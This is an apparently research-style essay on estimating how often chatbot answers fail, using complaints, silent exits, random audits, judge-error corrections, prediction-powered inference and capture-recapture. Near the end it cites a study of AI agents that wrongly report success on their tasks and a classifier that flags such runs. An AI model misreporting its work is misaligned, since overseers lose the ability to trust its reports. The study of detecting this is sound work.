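Return visits best measure how people react to answers that someone else has judged. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) sampled about 14,000 American smartphone users of an Apple assistant from two weeks in August 2021. Reviewers labeled one randomly chosen answer for each person and considered about 80% of the answers helpful.

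The researchers then measured how long each person took to use the assistant again. They used the Kaplan–Meier estimator because some people hadn't returned when the data ended. They also weighted users so that those who got helpful answers were similar to those who got unhelpful ones in device, type of request and previous activity.

An unhelpful answer made people slightly less likely to return. The gap in the share who had returned peaked at 3.2 percentage points after about 24 hours and was no longer statistically significant after about a week. The comparison assumes that no unmeasured difference between the groups affected whether they returned. It also concerns an older voice assistant that people used for routine tasks, and someone trying out a new chatbot may be quicker to give up on it.

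If the gap is similar for chatbots, return visits are almost useless for counting failures. With a gap of 3.2 points, rather than the 20 assumed in the earlier example, an error of half a point in the return rate of satisfied users would shift the estimated share of failed exits by 16 percentage points.

A second study by Xiu and colleagues looked at people who stopped using the assistant altogether. It followed 5,000 users for six months after a product launch and treated those with no activity in the first 60 days as new. For each request, the researchers calculated perplexity, a measure of how unusual the wording is to a language model. Perplexity averaged 10.6 for new users who soon dropped out and 7.5 for those who stayed. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful answer to high-perplexity requests as to low-perplexity ones.

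This fits the idea that people with harder requests get worse answers and leave, though the study didn't show that bad answers made them leave. New users who stayed may also have learned to ask for things the assistant could do. A student in the study by Ojewale and colleagues described going back to simple tasks with ChatGPT after getting frustrated. In both cases the requests in the log become easier over time, and the measured failure rate can fall even if the assistant hasn't improved.

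Surveys of active users have the same bias. Let s be the true share of satisfied users and Δ the amount by which dissatisfaction lowers the probability of returning. Under the simplifying assumptions that Xiu and colleagues make, including a stable number of active users, a survey would find a satisfied share of

s / [1 − (1 − s)Δ].

The illustration uses s = 60% and Δ = 0.3, which gives a survey result of 68%. But the largest measured gap was 0.032, which would give 60.8%, so the bias from short-term returns is small. Users who quit permanently could add more bias.

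### Trying again instead of leaving

Chatbot users may not be more likely to leave after a bad answer than after a good one. They can rephrase the question if the answer is bad, and may have no reason to stay once they get a good one. A silent exit is a sign of failure only if failures are more common among users who left than among those who stayed.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* suggests that many users who stay are unhappy with the previous answer. The researchers read 34 WildChat conversations in full and marked every user message after the first that contained feedback. Feedback appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards, and very little of it was positive. If even half of the second messages with feedback followed a failure, about 44% of the people who stayed had received a bad first answer. In that case, a would exceed b only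 if more than 44% of those who left after one answer had received a bad one.

That comparison is rough because the study counts requests for additional information as negative feedback, and many of these are ordinary refinements. Liang and colleagues make the same point about Adobe Express, where most rewording in the chat asks for changes such as a bluer design. Potts and Sudhof's counts show a similar pattern to the WildChat messages. They imply the judge found failures in about 57% of conversations with one user message and 71% of longer ones, though longer conversations also contain more answers that could fail.

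The task probably affects the ratio too. Of the conversations students submitted to Ojewale and colleagues, 80% of the coding ones had a follow-up message, compared with 69% of the writing ones. A disappointed programmer has a reason to stay, because they can run the code and paste in the error. An exit model fitted to both tasks together could show a rise in failures when users have only shifted from coding to writing.

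### How many known failures draw a complaint

Measuring the reporting rate directly requires judging the answers first and then checking how users reacted. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) did this on a small scale with a chatbot they ran on WhatsApp. They sampled about 360 questions from the first three months and rated each answer as acceptable or not. About 9% were unacceptable, mostly on subjects such as current news, product details and local information.

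The researchers counted a user as doubting an answer if the user corrected it, rephrased the question or asked for a new answer. Users did none of these things after nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers, so the reporting rate was a little over one-third. Most of the unchallenged errors came well into people's use of the service, so inexperience with the chatbot doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that users often didn't recognise the errors, but they can't confirm this from the log.

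With a reporting rate of 34%, the 2,000 complaints in the running example would imply a failure rate of about 6%. The 34% comes from only about 32 bad answers, so its margin of error runs from roughly 20% to 50%, which would put the failure rate between 4% and 10%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because 6% of the users sent 80% of the questions. The chatbot also had a "Get Better Answer" button under many of its replies, which made it easy to express doubt.

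The earlier figures were lower, at about 21% in Potts and Sudhof's ChatGPT conversations and 7% for BlenderBot. These rates describe different kinds of complaint, so a provider needs a reporting rate that covers exactly the signals it counts, rather than whichever of these it chooses.

Counting complaints in text can also go wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports a test in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, looked for feedback in whole conversations. It found 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged were correct. If a provider counted 2,000 complaints with this detector, the true number would be about 3,400. With a reporting rate of 20%, the estimated failure rate would rise from 10% to 17%. A newer model would probably do better, but the provider would still need to check its error rate.

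### Why people give up without objecting

For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included teachers and retired people, mainly used chatbots for simple questions.

The most common complaint, from ten of the 16, was that the chatbot lost track of the original goal. People often responded by repeating the request. If that failed, they started a new chat, switched to another chatbot or did the work themselves. One person stopped giving feedback once the chatbot got something basic wrong more than twice, and another gave up on a task after 15 to 20 minutes. Several said they could tell that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why.

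Sharma and colleagues group the obstacles into four barriers:

- The chatbot loses the shared goal, and the user stops trying to restore it.
- Checking an answer takes too much effort, so the user accepts it or only skims it.
- The user can't put the problem into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- The user gives too little detail for the chatbot to correct itself.

The second barrier hides errors that users never notice. The other three affect failures that users do notice, which could still show up in exits. One student who submitted conversations to Ojewale and colleagues stopped after a long coding session because it felt like "too much work to continue troubleshooting". A log would record this as an ordinary exit.

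Abandonment was especially common among the five inexperienced users, who said either that they hadn't known they could give feedback or that the chatbot had never asked for it. Sixteen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but even a moderate difference between groups could mislead a provider. Suppose beginners and experts each have 50,000 conversations. Beginners get bad answers 15% of the time and report 5% of them, while experts get bad answers 5% of the time and report 25%. The provider receives 375 complaints from beginners and 625 from experts, so beginners appear to have fewer failures when they actually have three times as many.

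The reporting rate also depends on the design of the product. Sharma and colleagues built a version of ChatGPT that let users highlight and comment on parts of an answer, among other aids. In a test, 20 people gave more and better feedback with it than with the ordinary version. A provider that adds such tools should expect more complaints even if the failure rate stays the same.

### Whether reported failures are typical

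The conversations that contain feedback aren't a random sample of all conversations. Sharma and colleagues cite a count in which 3.9% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback. The 30 out of 34 second messages described above are compatible with this low rate, because all 34 of those conversations had a second message and most users leave before sending one. Written complaints therefore come from people who were willing to continue, and a log will contain few complaints about failures that make people give up at once.

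The effect of the conversation's subject is less clear. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compared requests that led to negative feedback with randomly chosen ones. In LMSYS, where people mostly come to test and compare models, the requests that led to negative feedback were slightly more poorly written and more toxic. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, the two groups didn't differ meaningfully on either measure. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both datasets and weren't noticeably more common before negative feedback. The WildChat result is mildly reassuring, but the paper compared these requests with all requests, not with those that led to unreported failures.

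Praise may be less representative. Requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average in both datasets, and the researchers noticed that users often praised a model for answering something it should have refused. A correction that uses thumbs-up ratings to estimate how satisfied people behave could therefore be based on unusual users.

Asking users directly whether they are satisfied changes who responds, but the responses are still biased. In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (Park, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), Alexa sometimes followed an answer with "Did I answer your question?" Annotators also labelled 7,447 of these exchanges. When users said yes or no, the annotators agreed with them 97% of the time. The annotators judged that most users who ignored the question had received a satisfying answer. But Alexa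 couldn't ask users who interrupted it or told it to stop, and they were the most likely to be dissatisfied, so the responses were too positive.

How an answer is displayed can also affect whether people object to it. For popular prompts, compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of streaming a new one word by word. Chen and colleagues found that the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the text incorrect when it wasn't streamed. If users of an ordinary chatbot react the same way, changing how it displays answers could change the number of complaints without affecting accuracy.

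The biggest gap in the evidence is whether people report severe failures more often than minor ones. They might, because they care more about severe failures, and the eBay study found this pattern among dissatisfied buyers. But one person told Sharma and colleagues that a conversation can get so bad that you just restart it, which suggests that the worst failures could make users leave instead of complain. Suppose the running example has 10,000 failures, of which 2,000 are severe.

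| | Severe | Mild | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Complaints if users report 50% of severe failures and 12.5% of mild ones | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Complaints if users report 10% of severe failures and 22.5% of mild ones | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |

Both patterns produce 2,000 complaints, but the first makes failures look more serious than they are and the second makes them look less serious. The true failure rate is 10% in both, but a provider that measures reporting on only severe or only mild failures would get a different estimate. In the first pattern, a pilot study of only severe failures would find a reporting rate of 50% and put the failure rate at 4%, while a study of only mild failures would put it at 16%.

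## Extra data that could settle the rate

Most of these disagreements are about rates that a log doesn't contain: how often users report a failure, and how often they leave silently after good and bad answers. A provider can measure all of them by finding out what happened in a random sample of the conversations where nobody complained. The numbers in the running example below are again invented.

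### Checking a random sample of the silent

Survey researchers face the same problem when people ignore a questionnaire. In 1946, Hansen and Hurwitz proposed double sampling, in which researchers mail the questionnaire and then interview a random subset of the people who didn't reply. The subset represents everyone who didn't reply, so researchers don't have to assume that those people resemble the ones who did. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, notes that the method assumes almost everyone in the second sample responds.

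In the log of 100,000 conversations, the 2,000 complaints are like the returned questionnaires in a survey. Suppose the provider samples 500 silent exits and 500 conversations that continued without complaint, and careful reviewers determine which answers failed.

| What the log shows | Conversations | Audited | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 2,000 | – | – | 2,000 |
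| Silent exit | 38,000 | 500 | 125 (25%) | 9,500 |
| User continues without complaint | 60,000 | 500 | 40 (8%) | 4,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 165 | 16,300 |

If every complaint counts as a failure, the estimated failure rate is

0.02 + 0.38 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.08 = 16.3%.

The standard error comes from the two audited groups:

√(0.38² × 0.25 × 0.75/500 + 0.60² × 0.08 × 0.92/500) = 1.0 percentage point.

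The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 14.3% to 18.3%. Without the audit, a provider that knew only that users report 5% to 20% of failures would have a range of 10% to 40%. Checking one conversation in a hundred narrows that range from 30 points to four and requires no assumptions about why people leave.

Nearly all of this improvement comes from the random sample rather than the log's data on complaints and exits. If the provider had ignored complaints and exits and audited 1,000 conversations chosen at random from the whole log, the margin of error would have been 2.3 points instead of 2.0.

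Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, shows how hard it is to guess in advance whether people who don't respond differ from those who do. About 28,000 nurses in California (27% of those contacted) and 25,000 in Pennsylvania (39%) answered a mail survey. The researchers then drew 1,300 nonrespondents at random, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%. In California, 6.0% of the original respondents were men, compared with 10.6% of the nurses in the second sample. Yet the two groups rated their hospitals identically, so the difference in sex did not indicate a difference in opinion.

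Because the second sample is so much smaller than the first, adding it also made the estimates up to five times less precise where the two groups agreed. Smith remarks that it would have been better to know beforehand whether there was any bias. The lost precision matters less for a chat provider, because it can't estimate a failure rate from complaints alone.

### When part of the second sample is missing

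Double sampling has produced large corrections in medicine. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) studied 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 had stopped coming to their clinics. Health workers searched for a random sample of 2,892 of them by phone, bicycle and motorcycle. Weighting the results to represent everyone who had stopped coming raised the estimate of two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%.

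The health workers couldn't establish whether the patient was alive in about a quarter of the sampled cases. Of the rest, 17% had died. A rough calculation that ignores the sampling weights puts the share of the whole sample who had died between 13%, if all those with unknown status were alive, and 38%, if all of them had died. The high end can't be ruled out, because people who are hard to trace can be worse off. In *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, a smaller study of HIV patients, the 22 who remained lost after tracing had started treatment with much weaker immune systems than those still in care.

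An audit based on asking users has this weakness because many won't answer. One based on reading transcripts mostly avoids it, but only if the provider may read any conversation it samples. Suppose 40% of users forbid this, and the audit finds the same failure rates as before among the rest. The provider could then conclude only that the overall rate is between 11% and 50%, unless it assumes that the users who forbid reading get equally good answers.

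### Longer conversations

Frangakis and Rubin extended double sampling to survival analysis in 2001. Researchers follow up a representative subset of the people who dropped out, record when the event being studied happened to them, and use those results to represent the other dropouts. Johns Hopkins' *Software for Estimating Survival Curve with Double-Sampling Data* explains that this requires no assumption about how survival differs between dropouts and non-dropouts.

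The method transfers only partly to chats. A provider could audit a fifth of the silent exits at each turn, count each confirmed failure five times, and enter these as failures in the Kaplan–Meier calculation. That would remove the uncertainty over whether a particular exit was a failure. But researchers can trace what happens to a patient after they leave a study, whereas a conversation that has ended has no later turns to inspect, so the audit can't show when satisfied users would have met their first failure if they had stayed.

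Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti (2001), in *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article*, objected that the method was designed for "severely impoverished" data, whereas clinical studies often have detailed records of each patient's health before they dropped out. Chat providers have similar records in their transcripts, and a language model can read all of them.

### Keeping the estimate current between audits

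The audit also provides the values that the exit model needed from a pilot study. Of the estimated 16,300 failures, 2,000 led to a complaint, so the reporting rate r is 12.3%, with an interval of roughly 11% to 14%. The probability of a silent exit is a = 9,500/16,300 = 58.3% after a failure and b = 28,500/83,700 = 34.1% after a good answer. With these three values fixed, EM estimates only the failure rate p from each new log.

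Suppose the next month's 100,000 conversations include 2,450 complaints and 38,900 silent exits. The complaints imply a failure rate of 0.0245/0.123, or about 20%. The exits imply (0.389 − 0.341)/(0.583 − 0.341), which is also about 20%. The agreement is some evidence that the failure rate has risen.

Suppose instead that complaints rise to 2,450 but silent exits stay at 38,000. The complaints still imply a rate of 20%, while the exits imply no change from 16.3%. EM would estimate 18.9%, and the provider couldn't see the conflict from that number alone. To find it, the provider has to compare the model's predictions with the log. At 18.9%, the model predicts about 2,320 complaints and 38,630 silent exits, and the real counts differ from these by more than chance would explain. Perhaps a redesign made the thumbs-down button easier to find. A new audit would be sensible, because the old reporting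 rate no longer applies.

Even when the two signals agree, the exits deserve less trust, because slow replies alone can raise them.

### Correcting a judge for its known errors

If a language model labels the whole log, an audit can measure its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. The judge's measured rate combines the failures it catches with its false alarms:

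measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the correction with a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. For counting failures, its specificity is therefore 0.90 and its sensitivity 0.70. If it flags 19.8% of the conversations in the running example, the corrected rate is

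(0.198 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.098/0.60 = 16.3%.

This judge misses three failures in ten, but it still overstates the failure rate because good answers are so much more common than failures that its false alarms outnumber its misses. Its raw count would be right only if 25% of answers failed, and would understate the rate if more did. The raw count also understates changes in the rate, so a true improvement from 16.3% to 10% would appear as a fall from 19.8% to 16%.

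*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these two accuracy rates to correct the model's counts and included the uncertainty in both rates in their intervals. They had to assume that the model was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs.

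The correction can't help if the automatic check never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, and did not use the language-model judge's quality scores. When the measured rate is zero, the correction gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true rate is.

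A subtler danger is reusing an old correction after the assistant has changed. Suppose a new version still fails 16.3% of the time, but its mistakes are harder to spot and the judge's sensitivity drops from 70% to 50%. The judge now flags 16.5% of answers, which the old correction converts to an estimated failure rate of 10.9%. The provider would report that failures had fallen by a third, although the true rate had not changed.

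*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such differences in practice. The denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one judge marking biology questions, it was 0.18 on answers from one model and 0.53 on answers from another. In that subject, using the same correction for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the denominator separately for each model before trusting a shared correction, which removes much of the effort saved by sharing it.

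### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same judge and audit without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's rate for the whole log and subtracts the judge's average overcount in the audit. If the judge flags 19.8% of all conversations, and in a random audit it flags 3.5 percentage points more than the human reviewers do, the estimate is 16.3%.

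A refined version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate in the audit + λ × (judge's rate in the log − judge's rate in the audit).

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives the basic formula. The best value depends on the data and is about 0.5 for this judge. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for the running example, with 1,000 randomly chosen conversations labelled by people and a true failure rate of 16.3%. The margins are calculated with the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

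| Method | Sensitivity 70%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| PPI++ | 1.9 | 1.2 |

With the weaker judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than using the human labels alone. PPI++ does better than human labels alone in both columns, and with the better judge it gets the precision of about 3,500 human labels from 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, basic prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

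Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction anyway, because it can stay accurate when the failure rate changes. Suppose the provider keeps using last month's audit while the true rate rises to 30%. The first judge in the table would flag 28% of conversations. Subtracting last month's 3.5 points gives 24.5%, which is too low, while the older correction gives 30%. But the older correction is reliable here only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, and Fiedler's results give reason to doubt that they stay the same after a new release. A provider that draws a fresh random audit each month has little need for the older correction.

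Lee and colleagues also checked whether any judge was accurate enough for their method to beat using human labels alone. None of the seven judges was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model, was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Recent work adapts these methods to continuous monitoring, where a provider looks at the results every day and may stop labelling at any time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a method with human labels for 5% to 15% of items. The method's intervals remained valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were highly correlated, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items, a problem that agreement between judges can't reveal. Validity comes from randomly choosing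 which items people check, so poor judges only increase the number of human labels needed.

The judge can also change without notice, such as when its maker updates the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled answers. Since those answers never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In tests on two public datasets, the method attributed a silent model update to the judge in all 60 runs. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation, a common practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. But the fixed set can't show that a new assistant makes mistakes an unchanged judge tends to miss, so it doesn't replace fresh audits.

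### Asking random users for feedback

A provider that can't read transcripts could vary how strongly it prompts users for feedback. For example, it could show a random half of users a small feedback button and the other half a prominent question, "Did this answer help?"

| | Small button | Prominent question |
|---|---|---|
| Users who respond | 10% | 30% |
| Responses that report a failure | 30% | 27% |
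| Reported failures as a share of all users | 3.0% | 8.1% |

Because users were randomly assigned a version, the true failure rate is the same in both halves. If everyone who would use the small button would also answer the question, the question brought in an extra 20% of users, and 5.1/20 = 25.5% of them report a failure. *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) makes the same assumption about survey payments, that a larger payment never discourages anyone from responding. The estimate also requires that the prominent question not change what people report, for example by prompting them to check an answer they would otherwise have accepted.

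The experiment therefore measures the failure rate among eager users and among those who need a push, but not among the 70% who ignore both versions. The overall rate could still be anywhere from 8.1% to 78.1%, so the provider has to extrapolate to get a single number. If the 70% had the same failure rate as the users who needed a push, the overall rate would be 26%.

Another assumption gives a much lower answer. *Difference-in-differences Design with Outcomes Missing Not at Random* (2024) shows that a randomised incentive can identify the effect of a treatment if the bias from missing answers is the same with and without the incentive. Here, that means assuming the gap in failure rate between responders and non-responders is equal in both halves. That gap would have to be 15 points, which makes the overall rate 16.5%. The estimate is very sensitive to noise. If 31% of the small-button responses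 had reported a failure instead of 30%, it would drop to 13%.

In practice, requests to respond often persuade too few extra people to be useful. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) randomly assigned incentives and reminders in a survey of researchers, which raised the response rate from 1.9% to about 4.5%. More than 95% of the people who got the most encouragement still didn't answer. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) examined a survey that had randomised its advance postcard, title, questionnaire and how visible its payment was. These changes had no detectable effect on who responded, so the paper used records of repeated contact attempts instead.

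Providers should also record when each request was made. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) shows that randomising only the total number of requests isn't enough if people's responses depend on time. Someone who ignores a question in the middle of a task may answer it an hour later.

### Comparing two channels for complaints

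Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is capture-recapture, and a provider could try it with complaints that arrive in two ways. If n₁ failures appear in the first channel, n₂ in the second and m in both, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

N = n₁n₂/m.

Suppose the chat log contains 2,000 complaints, the support desk receives 815 reports about the same 100,000 conversations, and 100 failures appear in both. The support desk then received reports of 5% of the failures in the log, so it presumably received reports of about 5% of all failures. The estimated total is 815/0.05 = 16,300, which matches the audit.

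This method works only if the two channels are independent. Some people complain through both channels and others through neither, and a serious failure may prompt both a thumbs-down and an email. If 400 failures appeared in both channels as a result, the estimate would drop to 4,075, a quarter of the true number. If users who clicked thumbs-down instead felt no need to write to support, the method would overestimate the number of failures.

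Failures that nobody notices create the same positive dependence, because they appear in neither channel. If users noticed only half of the 16,300 failures, and the channels were independent for that half, the expected overlap would be 200. Capture-recapture would then estimate 8,150 failures, which is the number noticed and excludes all the others.

Epidemiologists who combine several sources of disease reports sometimes vary the assumed dependence and report how much the answer changes. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) describes this and a better solution, the "anchor stream", in which one of the two sources is a random sample. The other source can then be as unrepresentative as it likes. In *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), the estimate is the number of cases already reported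 plus the number found only by the random sample, divided by the probability of being sampled. For the chat log, that is

2,000 + 125/(500/38,000) + 40/(500/60,000) = 16,300,

the same calculation as the audit. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) adds a practical rule that applies equally to chats: choose the random sample after voluntary reporting has closed, so that being chosen can't affect who reports.

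### What a small audit can miss

Reviewers can miss failures, which can make an audit's estimate of the failure rate too low. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 of the coffee assistant's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect. If the reviewers in the running example overlooked a fifth of the failures and made no other errors, the true failure rate would be 19.9% instead of 16.3%.

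Other failures aren't visible to any reviewer, such as a recipe that was useless to a vegan who never mentioned their diet. The provider has to ask users about these, and some won't answer. It could review a random sample of conversations and also ask the same users whether the response met their needs. The review would catch mistakes that users didn't notice, and the users' answers would reveal needs that the transcript doesn't show. Non-response would then leave a gap only in the data on failures that reviewers can't see.

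Rare, severe failures are the hardest to count. If an audit of 1,000 random conversations finds none, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 3 in 1,000, so the full log of 100,000 conversations could still contain 300. If ten of the 100,000 contained a dangerous answer, the audit would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them.

Reviewing a larger share of suspicious conversations can help. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a simple classifier on runs in which an AI agent might wrongly report success. The 10% of runs it rated most suspicious contained 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language-model judge. If a provider had a classifier that worked as well for severe failures, 500 reviews in the flagged group would find about seven times as many as 500 reviews chosen at random. To estimate the overall rate, the provider would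 still need to review a random sample of the other 90% and weight the two groups by their true sizes. If the log contained 200 severe failures, 56 would be among the 90,000 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 500 from that group would probably contain none of them.
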